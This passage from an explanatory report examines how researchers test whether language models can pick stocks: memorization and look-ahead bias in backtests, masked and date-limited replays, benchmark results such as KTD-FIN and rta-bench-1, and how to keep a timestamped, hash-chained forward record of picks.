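A model that can reproduce old prices won't necessarily make better trades in a backtest, so researchers have also compared returns. In an early comparison, *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on headlines from 2015 to 2022. The model rated each headline as good, bad or unclear for the company's shares. A simulated portfolio bought the shares for about a day after good news and bet against them after bad news. Glasserman and Lin then replaced the names of the company and its products with "Blahblahblah" and ran the test again.

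In the period before the model's cutoff in September 2021, removing the names raised the average return before trading costs from 25.1 to 31.0 basis points a day on headlines collected from the web, and from 10.7 to 13.8 on Thomson Reuters headlines. Only the second increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. If memory of later prices was raising returns, removing the names should have lowered them.

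Glasserman and Lin concluded that general knowledge about a company can distract a model from the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 rated a headline about Pfizer buying Allergan, another drug company, as bad news for Allergan when the headline included the company's name and as good news when it didn't. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period. But the deal failed six months later and the shares fell 15%, so the model may have recalled the failure, which was no help for a one-day trade. A model's memory can make a backtest look worse as well as better.

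Later studies used stronger models and mostly found that memory inflated returns. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 stocks in two half-year periods. The market rose 13.8% in the first period, in 2021, and 13.4% in the second, in late 2024, after the model's cutoff. In the second period, the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. This suggests that memory inflated the 2021 results, but two half-years with similar index returns can differ in many other ways. The agents' designers may also have tuned them on years like 2021, in which case some of the drop is ordinary overfitting.

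The study included two more direct tests of memory. In one, the researchers altered the inputs for ten well-known stocks, for example by removing important events or replacing the prices with random ones. The agents still made the same decision 69% to 82% of the time. Memory could explain this, but so could a tendency to buy famous technology stocks.

The other test, which is more convincing, showed that a model can look skilled just because its training data included the test period. The researchers further trained two small models on financial data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the first half of 2022, which the new training data covered, rose from 51.6% to 72.2% for one model and from 54.7% to 76.5% for the other. On data that neither model had seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

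In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) ran a similar before-and-after comparison on five large technology stocks. A set of agents built on DeepSeek 3.2 beat a buy-and-hold portfolio of the five by 20.7 percentage points in mid-2021 and trailed it by 1.0 point in late 2024. Benhenda also tested simple trading rules that had no memory. One, which bought recent losers, did 10.8 points worse against buy-and-hold in the second period than in the first. A change in the market could therefore account for a good part of the agents' 21.7-point drop.

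Economic forecasts show the same gap. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. When they used prompts to simulate forecasts from past dates, ChatGPT was about as accurate as existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 598 earnings announcements by large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang gave the model only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates, and asked whether the stock would beat the S&P 500 around the announcement. The model was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3% for those after it. The prompt contained no news or prices, so memory is the most likely reason for the difference.

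Wang also tested full trading agents. When the prompt named the stock, one built on Google's Gemini earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before its cutoff and lost 25.5 after it. Some of that swing may be due to the market, because buying before every announcement, which requires no memory, also made almost all of its profit in 2020. But the agent's gain appeared only when the prompt named the stock, which is hard to explain without memory.

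### What backtests are still good for

Li, Wang and Ma argue that the period after the training cutoff is too short for statistically reliable conclusions, which is a problem for anyone who would give up on backtests and use only data from that period. A short test after the cutoff also can't confirm the results of a long one before it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that memory may have inflated the earlier result even if accuracy is similar in both, because a small sample would probably miss even a large difference.

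A backtest is still useful for rejecting bad ideas because it can quickly cover booms and crashes. If a strategy loses money after costs in most past periods, even though the tester kept the best of many versions and the model may have known what happened next, there is little reason to run it on a paper portfolio for a year. A backtest may also reject a good strategy, because Glasserman and Lin found that a model's knowledge can also hurt its results. But it will reliably expose simpler faults, such as trading so often that costs consume the gains.

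Research on ordinary strategies also gives some reason not to dismiss backtests. McLean and Pontiff found that the returns on their predictors did not disappear entirely, even after publication. Li, Wang and Ma ranked 11 language models by Sharpe ratio on S&P 500 data and found that the ranking for 2010 to 2020 was similar to the ranking for 2025, after the models' cutoffs. The rank correlation was 0.78 before any correction for memory. However, the market rose in both periods, so models that stayed invested would have ranked well in both.

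A comparison between two versions of the same agent is often more reliable than either version's return, because both have the same memory. In his earlier benchmark, Wang added a single rule about holding cash to the prompt of a GPT-based agent. The rule cut the agent's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the cut appeared in all six pairs of runs. Memory of old prices is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference, so the backtest is good evidence that the agent follows the rule, though not that the rule will make money.

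The risk also depends on what the model has to do. Lopez-Lira and colleagues consider it usually safe to have a model extract names, dates and reported figures from old documents, because later events don't change the right answer. They don't extend this to judging tone, as the housing example shows. Sury, whose students use language models to score the tone of earnings calls, argues that scoring tone leads to much less bias than asking whether a stock will rise, though he agrees that some remains. He suggests checking whether the scores still work for companies that get little press coverage, which is sensible because GPT-4o was much worse at recalling the share prices of small companies.

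## Can a controlled replay of the past replace a live record?

Some researchers have given up on testing language models on past data. In DeepFund and LiveTradeBench, for example, AI agents traded current markets, so no model could have read about the outcomes. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* gives the same reason for using a live paper account.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlphaForgeBench* that live tests have created a "reproducibility crisis". The results depend on the days when the test ran, so nobody can repeat them, even to try a newer model. A single live run also depends on chance. Zhang and colleagues found that models made completely different sequences of trades on identical data, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model's output repeatable.

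They solve this by having the model write a trading strategy as code, which makes the same trades every time it runs on the same prices. Six models wrote strategies for 903 requests, and the researchers ran the code on prices for five US stocks and two cryptocurrencies from January 2021 to January 2026. Five attempts by the same model at the same request usually gave similar results.

This makes the test repeatable, but it doesn't prevent hindsight from affecting the results. Most of those five years are probably in the models' training data, and the assets include Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin, which a tester in 2021 might not have chosen. The test measures how well a model writes trading rules, so its results may be little help in judging the stocks a chatbot recommends when someone asks it directly.

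A controlled replay is meant to combine the repeatability of a backtest with the protection of a live test. Testers rely on four main controls, often together, and each has a weakness.

### Testing only after the training cutoff

The simplest control is to replay only dates after the model's training cutoff. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for March 2 to May 1, 2026, using S&P 500 companies. Every run came with a "contamination certificate", which checks, among other things, that the model's cutoff precedes the test. In the daily-trading version, Claude Opus 4.7 did best of five models, earning 13.7% after costs while an S&P 500 fund earned 5.8%.

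But the test covered only 44 trading days, and the ranking depended on how often the models traded. GPT-5 came first when each model built one portfolio and held it for the two months, but last when the models could trade every day. The test period came after the models' training, but the researchers had adjusted their prompts on data that overlapped with it. They describe the returns as "not validated alpha".

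The cutoff itself may be uncertain. Cai and colleagues put DeepSeek 3.2's cutoff at about July 2025, while Benhenda puts it at July 2024 and uses July to December 2024 as the period after the cutoff. If the later date is right, that whole period may be in the training data, and the drop in returns described in the previous section can't be due to the training data ending.

Testers also compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff to measure memory. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this comparison is uninformative. Four leading models failed the check on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, so memory could not have been the reason. A model knows more about the world just before its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts tend to get worse with time even if nothing has leaked.

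Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest alone can't separate this effect from leakage or from real skill. The tester needs outside information, such as a matched control that is known to be clean. They used such methods on five models whose scores had looked suspicious and found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

### Hiding names and dates

A tester can use a longer period by hiding which stocks and dates the model is given. In KTD-FIN, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues published in May 2026, each stock gets an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date becomes a day number. When the model looks up a stock, the software translates the alias, fetches the data and returns it with the name hidden again. Returns and volatility stay the same, so a method based on price patterns should still work.

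Real stock codes alone can be enough to make a model trade. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model called Step-3.5-Flash a list of real codes with no prices, it bought shares and lost 0.16%. When the list contained aliases instead, it stayed entirely in cash. In another version, the only market data the model saw were prices, volumes and measures based on them. With real codes, it still justified its purchases by calling one company a "liquor leader" and another a "defensive utility", whereas with aliases it cited only figures such as recent returns and volatility.

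The researchers then tested whether the masking worked by giving ten models the masked data for 200 stock-date pairs and asking them to identify the stock and the date.

| Task | Best model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the stock in one guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Name the stock in five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Name the date to within 7 trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Name both (five guesses for the stock) | 1.5% | 0.0% |

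Zhu and colleagues may be too generous in considering the remaining leakage negligible, because knowing the date alone can be valuable. The Chinese index rose 24.3% between September 9 and November 15, 2024, and a model that recognized those weeks could have profited by buying almost anything. A trading agent also sees the same aliases day after day, which gives it more clues than a single snapshot. However, the two models best at guessing dates, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came ninth and seventh out of ten in the trading test, so there is no sign that they benefited.

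Masking also removes knowledge that an investor would want the model to use, such as what a company sells. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that masking may degrade the meaning of a text. When Zhu and colleagues ran three other models with and without masking over ten short periods, the median return was 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points lower with masking. Masking could have lowered returns by blocking the models' memory of later prices or only by removing useful knowledge about the companies, and the returns alone are not enough to tell which.

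### Models trained only on old text

A *date-limited model* is trained only on text from before the test period, so it has no memory of that period. Benhenda tested three such commercial models, called Pitinf, with an effective cutoff of January 2020. The table shows by how many percentage points each method beat or trailed a buy-and-hold portfolio of the same five technology stocks.

| Method | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 |
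|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (ordinary model) | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (ordinary model) | +20.7 | -1.0 |
| Pitinf-Small | -0.3 | +0.1 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Simple momentum rule | +8.0 | +5.8 |

The date-limited models did about equally well in both periods, as you would expect if neither period was in their training data. But five stocks and two half-years are too few to show that the largest model has skill, and a simple rule that bought recent winners did about as well. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check what went into them.

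Researchers have built their own date-limited models too. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) names the cost of computing power and the shortage of old text as the two main obstacles. A chat model described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) was trained on 70 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2.2 trillion for an ordinary model of similar size. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, while Pitinf-Large has more than 500 billion.

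These small models may pick stocks badly just because they are too weak for the task, so they are more useful for checking how much of an earlier result depends on leakage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* estimates that at least 54% of the apparent power of news to predict returns remains when leakage is impossible. The true share may be higher, because the date-limited model was also weaker than the ordinary models it was compared with.

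At best, a good result from a date-limited model shows that a language model could have made money from the information available at the time. It doesn't show that the model an investor would use could do the same.

### Releasing news by publication time

Even a model with no memory of the period can see the future if the tester gives it tomorrow's news. In *OpenPM*, every piece of information carries the time at which it became available, and the software applies one rule:

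*show the record at decision time T only if its availability time ≤ T*

In the replay, a quarterly report appears at the time the US securities regulator accepted it, not on the last day of the quarter. News articles appear 30 minutes after publication. Economic statistics appear with the values available at the time, because governments often revise them later.

The headline rule from the start of this report shows how much timing can matter. It gained 32.0 basis points per trade when news was matched to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 when Wang matched them by publication time. Most of the difference came from headlines published after the close. The rule earned 103.0 basis points per trade on these headlines when they were matched by date, because it got credit for price moves that had happened before anyone could trade. It lost 8.3 per trade on them when the correct times were used.

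Wang also sorted the headlines into 22 groups by type of event and by whether they were good or bad for the stock. Five groups had a statistically significant link with the next day's return when Wang matched headlines to returns by date, but none did when Wang used publication times. Companies often release results in the evening, and 39% of the headlines with new earnings information came out after the market closed.

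But seeing the news too early doesn't always help. When Wang let AI agents read the evening's headlines before deciding, their returns did not measurably improve. Their orders still went through at the next morning's opening price, which already reflected the news.

Timing errors are easy to miss, so Wang built an automatic check. It replays an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information from the future must have leaked. To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak, including a time-zone error that made headlines appear four hours early. The first version missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs, because it tested days on which the agents made no decisions. When he moved the check to decision days, it caught all 48 planted leaks.

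The list of stocks can leak information as well. Xu and colleagues give the example of FinCon, a trading system whose designers considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so a company's selection depended partly on its news coverage during the test. None of the 14 studies in their review for which timing was relevant fully documented when its inputs became available. Eleven of the 16 studies for which a model's memory was relevant did not address that problem at all.

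### Ten models on Chinese stocks

KTD-FIN combines masking with an analysis of where the returns came from. Ten models traded the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 1, 2024 to April 10, 2026. Each model started with a million yuan and could look up prices and indicators but not news. It traded at the next day's opening price and paid fees. Zhu and colleagues ran each model several times and ranked the models by median return.

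Five of the ten models beat the index, which returned 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus led with 85.3%, followed by GPT-5.5 (61.3%), Doubao-Seed-2.0 (61.0%), Claude Opus 4.7 (58.8%) and MiniMax-M2.7 (56.3%). The worst, Kimi-K2.6, lost 24.2%. On a typical leaderboard, the top five would look like skilled investors.

But beating the index was common in this period. The researchers also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models trained on data up to 2022, and 14 of them beat the index too. A portfolio could do so by holding more of the kinds of stocks that happened to do well.

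To separate this from stock picking, the researchers ran a regression across all the stocks on each trading day:

*stock's return = common return + sum of (stock's style exposure × style's return) + residual*

The analysis used nine styles, including momentum and volatility. The residual is the part of a stock's return that neither the market nor its style explains. The portfolio's *selection alpha* for the day is the sum of its holdings' residuals, each multiplied by the holding's weight.

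Suppose the common return is 1% and volatile stocks earn an extra 0.5% per unit of exposure. A stock with an exposure of 2 should return 2%. If it returns 3%, the residual is 1%, and a 10% holding adds 0.1 percentage points of selection alpha.

The table shows each part's contribution over the whole period, in percentage points. These are averages over each model's runs, so the totals don't match the median returns above.

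| Model | Total | Selection alpha | Common return | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +35.0 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | -0.7 | +41.8 | +29.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +53.3 | -4.7 | +42.5 | +15.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +48.6 | -7.4 | +29.6 | +26.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +33.3 | -13.7 | +29.5 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | -14.9 | +40.0 | +11.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | -38.5 | +38.3 | +23.6 |
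| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +18.6 | -43.0 | +38.5 | +23.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | +5.1 | -61.9 | +39.5 | +27.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | -23.7 | -77.8 | +32.1 | +22.0 |

Every model gained from the market and from its investment style, but only Claude Opus 4.7 avoided a negative selection alpha. Its +0.2 points over more than two years is effectively zero. The leading models' good returns therefore came almost entirely from the rise in the market and, to a lesser extent, from the kinds of stocks they held.

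The large negative figures may partly reflect too much trading. The four models with the worst selection alpha also traded the most, buying and selling 73 to 101 times the portfolio's value each year. At the benchmark's fees, that would cost about 7% to 10% of its value a year, and selection alpha may include some of this cost.

KTD-FIN covers one market and one period, and gives its models no news or company accounts. It is good evidence that these models could not pick Chinese stocks from price data alone, but it doesn't test whether they could do so by reading news and accounts.

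### Six models in three US markets

Wang's rta-bench-1, a benchmark from November 2026, does include news. It replays the US market in 2020 (a crash and recovery), in 2022 (a long decline) and from January to November 2026 (a rise). After every fifth trading day, each agent received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies and could hold shares in up to ten of them. Orders went through at the next opening price, with trading costs. Wang ran each period both with real names and with names and dates hidden.

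None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error was typically 7.2 points a year, so only an alpha of about 14% a year would have been significant. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from -4.7% to 0.1%, so these agents were unlikely to have a positive edge on average. Market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

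The results for individual decisions were similar. Only half of the 9,101 purchases and sales gained or saved money relative to an S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. In the random-choice test described earlier, the agents did about as well as randomly chosen stocks from the same sectors.

The agents also timed the market poorly. When it peaked in February 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks on average. By the low in March they had cut this to 14%, and at the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to only 42%. A simple trend-following rule earned 67.4% that year, more than any agent.

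Wang also tested how much the models had memorized. He asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

Yet this memory didn't seem to help the model trade. Its forecasts were no better when it saw the real names. Across all the models, runs with real names returned 1.3 points more on average, but mainly because the agents held more stock. By contrast, in Wang's separate study of earnings announcements, an agent made money before its cutoff only when it saw the names. The effect of memory seems to depend on the task, so it's worth measuring in each test.

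The biggest limitation is that all six models were small or mid-size, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had no tools, long-term memory or private data. A larger model with better information might do better. KTD-FIN's results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 give some reason to doubt this, but those models saw only prices. The benchmark also covers only large companies, so it doesn't show how well an AI would pick small ones, whose prices may take longer to reflect news.

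### What a replay can reject and what it can't establish

A replay is especially useful for finding out why a system makes money, because the tester can change one thing and run the same days again. For example, Wang compared 18 pairs of runs from two models, with and without headlines. Removing the headlines changed the average return by -0.3 points, with an interval from -3.4 to +2.7. Giving the agents headlines about the wrong companies didn't measurably lower their returns either. These results would be good evidence against a company's claim that one of these agents makes money by reading the news.

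A replay can therefore reject several explanations for a good return. If the profit disappears when news arrives at the correct time, the system didn't earn it by reading the news. If a portfolio with the same market and style exposure earns as much, the return isn't evidence of stock picking. As with any backtest, a system that fails even with some leakage is a poor candidate for real money. But the failure rules out only the version tested, because another model or prompt might do better, and masking could have hidden something the system needed.

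A good replay can't show that a system will make money. The tester may have missed a leak, or the vendor may have given the wrong cutoff. A public benchmark such as Wang's can also become less reliable, like any holdout, as builders adjust their prompts to its three periods.

The most direct way to judge a replay is to compare it with live results. *FinForesight* (2026) compares forecasts of past events, all from after the training cutoff, with forecasts of events that are still open. Stricter limits on what the systems could look up brought their scores on past events closer to their live scores. This suggests that careful controls make a replay more realistic, but a tester still needs live results to know how realistic it is.

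Some replay benchmarks also include live tests. *PortBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI portfolio managers, has a live mode because its historical data may overlap with the models' training data. Its first live test covered six models over 12 trading days in July 2026. That is far too short to judge skill, but a live test can continue for as long as the system stays the same. It makes sense to use a replay to choose which version to test live, then freeze that version and start logging its picks.

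## How is a record kept so that it can be trusted?

A forward record is better evidence than a backtest only if other people can check that the picks came before the outcomes and that none are missing. Keeping such a record takes a spreadsheet and a timestamping service. You write down the rules of the test, log every output before the market can react, and score the log by rules you chose in advance.

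### Writing the plan

The plan should settle every choice that could otherwise depend on how the picks turn out. This is an example for a small test:

| Decide in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name and settings |
| Prompt | Full text, used in a new conversation each time |
| Tools and data | Web search on; prices from one named source |
| Stock universe | The S&P 100 companies on the start date |
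| Decision time | Every Monday between 6 p.m. and midnight, New York time |
| Sizing rule | 5% of the portfolio per purchase, at most 20 positions |
| Holding period | 20 trading days, from opening price to opening price |
| Benchmark portfolio | A fund that tracks the S&P 100, with dividends |
| Main measure | Yearly alpha after costs |
| Review date | Two years after the start |

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) published a plan that is simple enough to copy. From April 2025 to January 2026, they asked four chatbots to score all 35 companies in Spain's IBEX 35 index at the start of each month. A simulated portfolio bought the five companies with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest, in equal amounts, and held these positions until the end of the month. The benchmark was the index with dividends included. The paper includes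 the prompts and a chart of the model versions used each month, except for Perplexity, which doesn't disclose which model answers a question.

The model's name belongs in every log entry as well as in the plan. STEWARD, which traded a live paper account in 2026, used models from two vendors and switched automatically when one failed, so the plan alone wouldn't show which model made a given decision.

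Fixing the review date in advance matters because results change over time. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a test they checked repeatedly as data came in. Its p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong from luck alone, went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277. Someone free to stop at any time could have stopped at the first figure and reported a discovery.

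### Logging before the market can react

The safest time to collect picks is when the exchange is closed. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) queried a chatbot about roughly 1,000 large US companies after the 4 p.m. close and finished before the next morning's open. They then simulated the portfolio's trades at the opening price.

A record should contain the whole input and the whole output, including the reasoning. STEWARD's operators stored every response from the start, but they stored complete inputs only from April 12, four days after trading began, so nobody can rerun the earliest decisions exactly. Inputs can also explain behavior that otherwise looks like bad judgment. Barton and colleagues found an agent that had opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions its user had already deleted.

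If the model searches the web, the record should include the text of each page it opened, with the address and the time. Pages change, and Chen and Pu point out that nobody can later recreate the information that was available on a given night. Saved pages also help identify mistakes. In Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's test, one chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, and another answer relied on a closing price that didn't exist. Such picks should stay in the record uncorrected, because someone following the recommendations would have acted on the same mistakes.

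### Hashes and timestamps

A log on your own computer proves little, because you could edit it. A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Changing a single comma gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The procedure is:

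1. Save the evening's entry as a file and calculate its hash.
2. Before the market opens, send the hash to an outside service that records the time.
3. After the outcome, publish the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare.

The hash doesn't reveal the picks, so they can stay private until the last step. If the entry is as short as "buy X", though, someone could hash every possible pick until one matched. Adding a line of random characters to the file prevents this.

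You can also link the entries into a chain:

*hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

Each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the hash before it. Changing entry 12 therefore changes its hash and every later one, so one outside timestamp on the latest hash covers the whole log up to that point. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for AI portfolio managers, uses a chain like this and notes that without an outside anchor, such as a timestamp, the owner could replace the entire log and recalculate every hash.

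Mohanty (2026) notes in *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting* that the hashes in his own study show that a file is unchanged, but not when it was written. The date has to come from a third party. One option is a signed timestamp under the internet standard RFC 3161. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes these timestamps, along with public logs that allow additions but no deletions, though readers still have to trust you if you run such a log yourself.

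Two papers from outside finance show why an outside timestamp matters. The predictions in *Inside the Trap* (2026), a computer-systems paper, reached the code-hosting site GitHub at 12:32:44, 46 seconds after the time recorded on the researchers' own machine. The experiments were already running, but none finished before 14:36:50, so the predictions came before the results. For *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the researchers hashed 37 predictions in a private repository and, as they disclose, had no outside timestamp. The predictions may well be honest, since many of them failed, but readers have only the researchers' word for the dates.

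Even an accurate timestamp doesn't show that a log is the only one its owner kept. Suppose someone runs the 32 unskilled prompts from the earlier example, timestamps 32 separate logs every evening, and publishes the best one a year later. That log will still pass every hash and date check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system for tamper-evident logs, excludes completeness from its goals. You can reduce the problem by announcing the log publicly before the first entry, numbering the entries, and posting a hash on every scheduled date, so that readers would notice a gap. They still couldn't see logs kept under another name, which a later section discusses.

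### Why one run isn't enough

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the plan should call for several runs. Chen and Pu queried 30 stocks about 350 times each. When they split the repeated scores for each stock and day into two random halves, the averages of the two halves had a correlation of 0.942. But the correlation between the full averages and the single answers used in the main study was only 0.629. Chen and Pu consider this reassuring. I think the lower figure is more relevant to someone who asks once and buys, and it suggests that a single answer depends a good deal on chance.

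There are two sensible ways to use parallel runs. The portfolio can follow the median of five answers, for example, or each run can have its own paper portfolio, with all five reported. The second takes more work but shows how much results differ by chance. In Barton and colleagues' tests, agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. In one pair that differed only by a 15-minute shift in schedule, one agent lost $88 and the other made $21. A difference between two systems is weak evidence that one is better if copies of the same system differ by more.

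Repeated runs don't remove a bias that all of them share, and asking different models may not either. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, kept a ledger of daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock, they nearly always agreed on "buy", and the average correlation between their errors was 0.96. The number of independent opinions that three such models are worth is:

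*3 / (1 + 2 × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03*

### Turning words into a position

Advice such as "Attractive, but consider waiting for the results" doesn't state a clear position. Cowles had readers grade forecasts like this, but with a chatbot it's easier to ask for a fixed format. Chen and Pu's prompt required a choice between "buy", "wait" and "sell", along with scores from -5 to +5 for several horizons. Their portfolio held the 20 stocks with the highest scores, and they broke ties at the cutoff by choosing the larger company.

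Vague instructions from the investor also need to be converted into numerical limits. *OpenPM* defines "conservative" as at most 5% in any one stock and at least 10% in cash, while "aggressive" allows up to 25% in one stock.

Two reasonable rules can produce opposite results from the same text. Suppose an AI gives three stocks scores of 4, 1 and 1, and they then return -6%, +5% and +4% relative to the benchmark. The portfolio has 15% of its money to invest in them.

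| Rule | Positions | Effect on the portfolio's relative return |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 5%, 5%, 5% | +0.15 points |
| In proportion to score | 10%, 2.5%, 2.5% | -0.38 points |

Real differences can be much larger. Cai and colleagues applied two simple rules to the same saved scores from DeepSeek-based analysts. Putting equal amounts into the top-scoring stocks returned 8.0% over two months. Choosing among stocks with positive scores and putting more money into the less volatile ones returned 0.6%.

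A record also needs a rule for what "sell" means. Me2, one of the policies in Zhang's ledger, bought on a combined signal from the three models and sold when DeepSeek's call was "sell". It looked cautious, with a beta of 0.69, when Zhang scored each sale as a 20-day bet against the stock. Its beta was 1.63 when he scored the portfolio that the trades implied, in which a sale only reduced a holding.

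### Scoring rules

Most scoring disputes come from events that nobody planned for. These rules are workable, though others would be too:

| Event | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purchase or sale | Use the first opening price after the timestamp |
| Dividend | Add it as cash if the portfolio held the shares before the ex-dividend date |
| Split | Adjust the number of shares |
| Merger | Take the cash or new shares that holders received |
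| Delisting | Use the first price at which a holder could have sold, or zero if there was none |
| Trading halt | Keep the position until trading resumes |
| "Hold" | Keep any existing position; otherwise buy nothing |
| Refusal or unreadable answer | Log it and treat it as "hold" |
| Failed call | Retry once before the deadline, then treat it as "hold" |
| Costs | Charge a fixed rate on every trade |

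Leaving out a delisted stock can make a loss look like a gain. If nine picks gain 5% each and the tenth goes bankrupt and loses all its value, the average return is -5.5%. A spreadsheet that drops the tenth because its price is missing will show +5%.

Retries need a strict rule because a tester could otherwise keep asking until they got an answer they liked. Mohanty allowed one retry, and only for answers cut off by the length limit. Of 865 daily scores, 50 failed at first. Of those, 44 qualified for a retry, and 41 succeeded on it. He left the remaining nine dates blank.

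The log should include what each tool returned, because a failed call can go unnoticed. In one of Barton and colleagues' tests, 14.9% of tool calls returned an error even though the software reported that the call had gone through. An agent may then be choosing stocks without the data it asked for. Barton and colleagues also calculate profits from the recorded trades rather than relying on the profits that agents report.

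"Hold" answers and cash positions are part of the result. Zhang's ledger doesn't score holds as calls, which is reasonable for a hit rate but leaves out missed gains. Cai and colleagues excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash from one comparison because it had kept everything in cash. They disclosed this, but a forward record should include all-cash portfolios in its table.

The tester should apply the same trading costs throughout, or recalculate the whole record at one rate. The fee in Barton and colleagues' paper-trading accounts went from 4.5 basis points per trade to 14.5 and then 5.5, so they restated all profits at 5.5. A later section covers whether a real order would have filled at the logged price.

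### A sample entry

Suppose we apply the example plan to stock X in a $100,000 paper portfolio. The prompt is: "Rate company X's shares from -5 to +5 on whether they will beat the S&P 100 over the next 20 trading days. Give your reasons." Under the plan, we run the prompt five times, buy the stock if the median score is at least 2, and deduct a cost of 10 basis points per trade.

| Time | Log |
|---|---|
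| Monday, 6:00 p.m. | Entry 17: model version, full prompt, settings |
| 6:10 p.m. | Scores of +3, +2, +4 and +1; one call fails, and its retry gives +3 |
| 6:15 p.m. | Median +3, so buy 5%; all answers and web pages saved |
| 6:20 p.m. | Hash of this entry and the previous hash, timestamped by an outside service |
| Tuesday, 9:30 a.m. | Buy 100 shares at $50.00 for $5,000; cost $5.00 |
| Trading day 8 | Dividend of $0.25 per share: $25.00 in cash |
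| Trading day 12 | Two-for-one split: 200 shares |
| Open after 20 trading days | Sell 200 shares at $26.40 for $5,280; cost $5.28 |

The profit is $5,280 + $25 − $5,000 − $5 − $5.28 = $294.72, or 5.9% of the purchase. If the benchmark fund returned 4.0%, including dividends, between the same two openings, the pick beat it by 1.9 percentage points and added about 0.09 points to the portfolio's relative return. A script that missed the split and compared $26.40 with $50.00 would have logged a 47% loss.

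The entries made on Monday never change. If you later find a typing error, add a dated correction and leave the original in place.

### How a record gets spoiled

**Backfilled entries** often start with a technical problem. Claude's API failed on November 23 and 24, 2026, so Zhang produced the model's calls later from the same days' inputs. He disclosed this, and the calls came too late to affect his 20-day results. Still, a strict log would leave those days blank. Me2's history is a bigger problem because its rules date from July 26 but the ledger applies them back to February, which makes the earlier part a backtest. Zhang therefore describes the results as in-sample.

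Human review can cause the same problem. In one version of Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's test, people checked and corrected the chatbots' scores, sometimes continuing after the first trading day of the month, when the simulated positions began. The reviewers were supposed to use only earlier information, but they could have seen how prices were moving.

Deleted losing recommendations are easiest to spot when entries are numbered and the schedule is public. A subtler way to hide losses is to report only closed positions, which makes an agent look good if it sells its winners and keeps its losers. The record should therefore include open positions at their market value on the review date.

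**Changing the benchmark midway** can make a poor record look good. Suppose a portfolio gains 5% in each half of a year. Index A gains 8% and then 3%, while index B gains 3% and then 8%. Over the full year, the portfolio returns 10.3% and both indexes return 11.2%. But a tester who compares the portfolio with B in the first half and A in the second can report a lead of 2 percentage points in each half.

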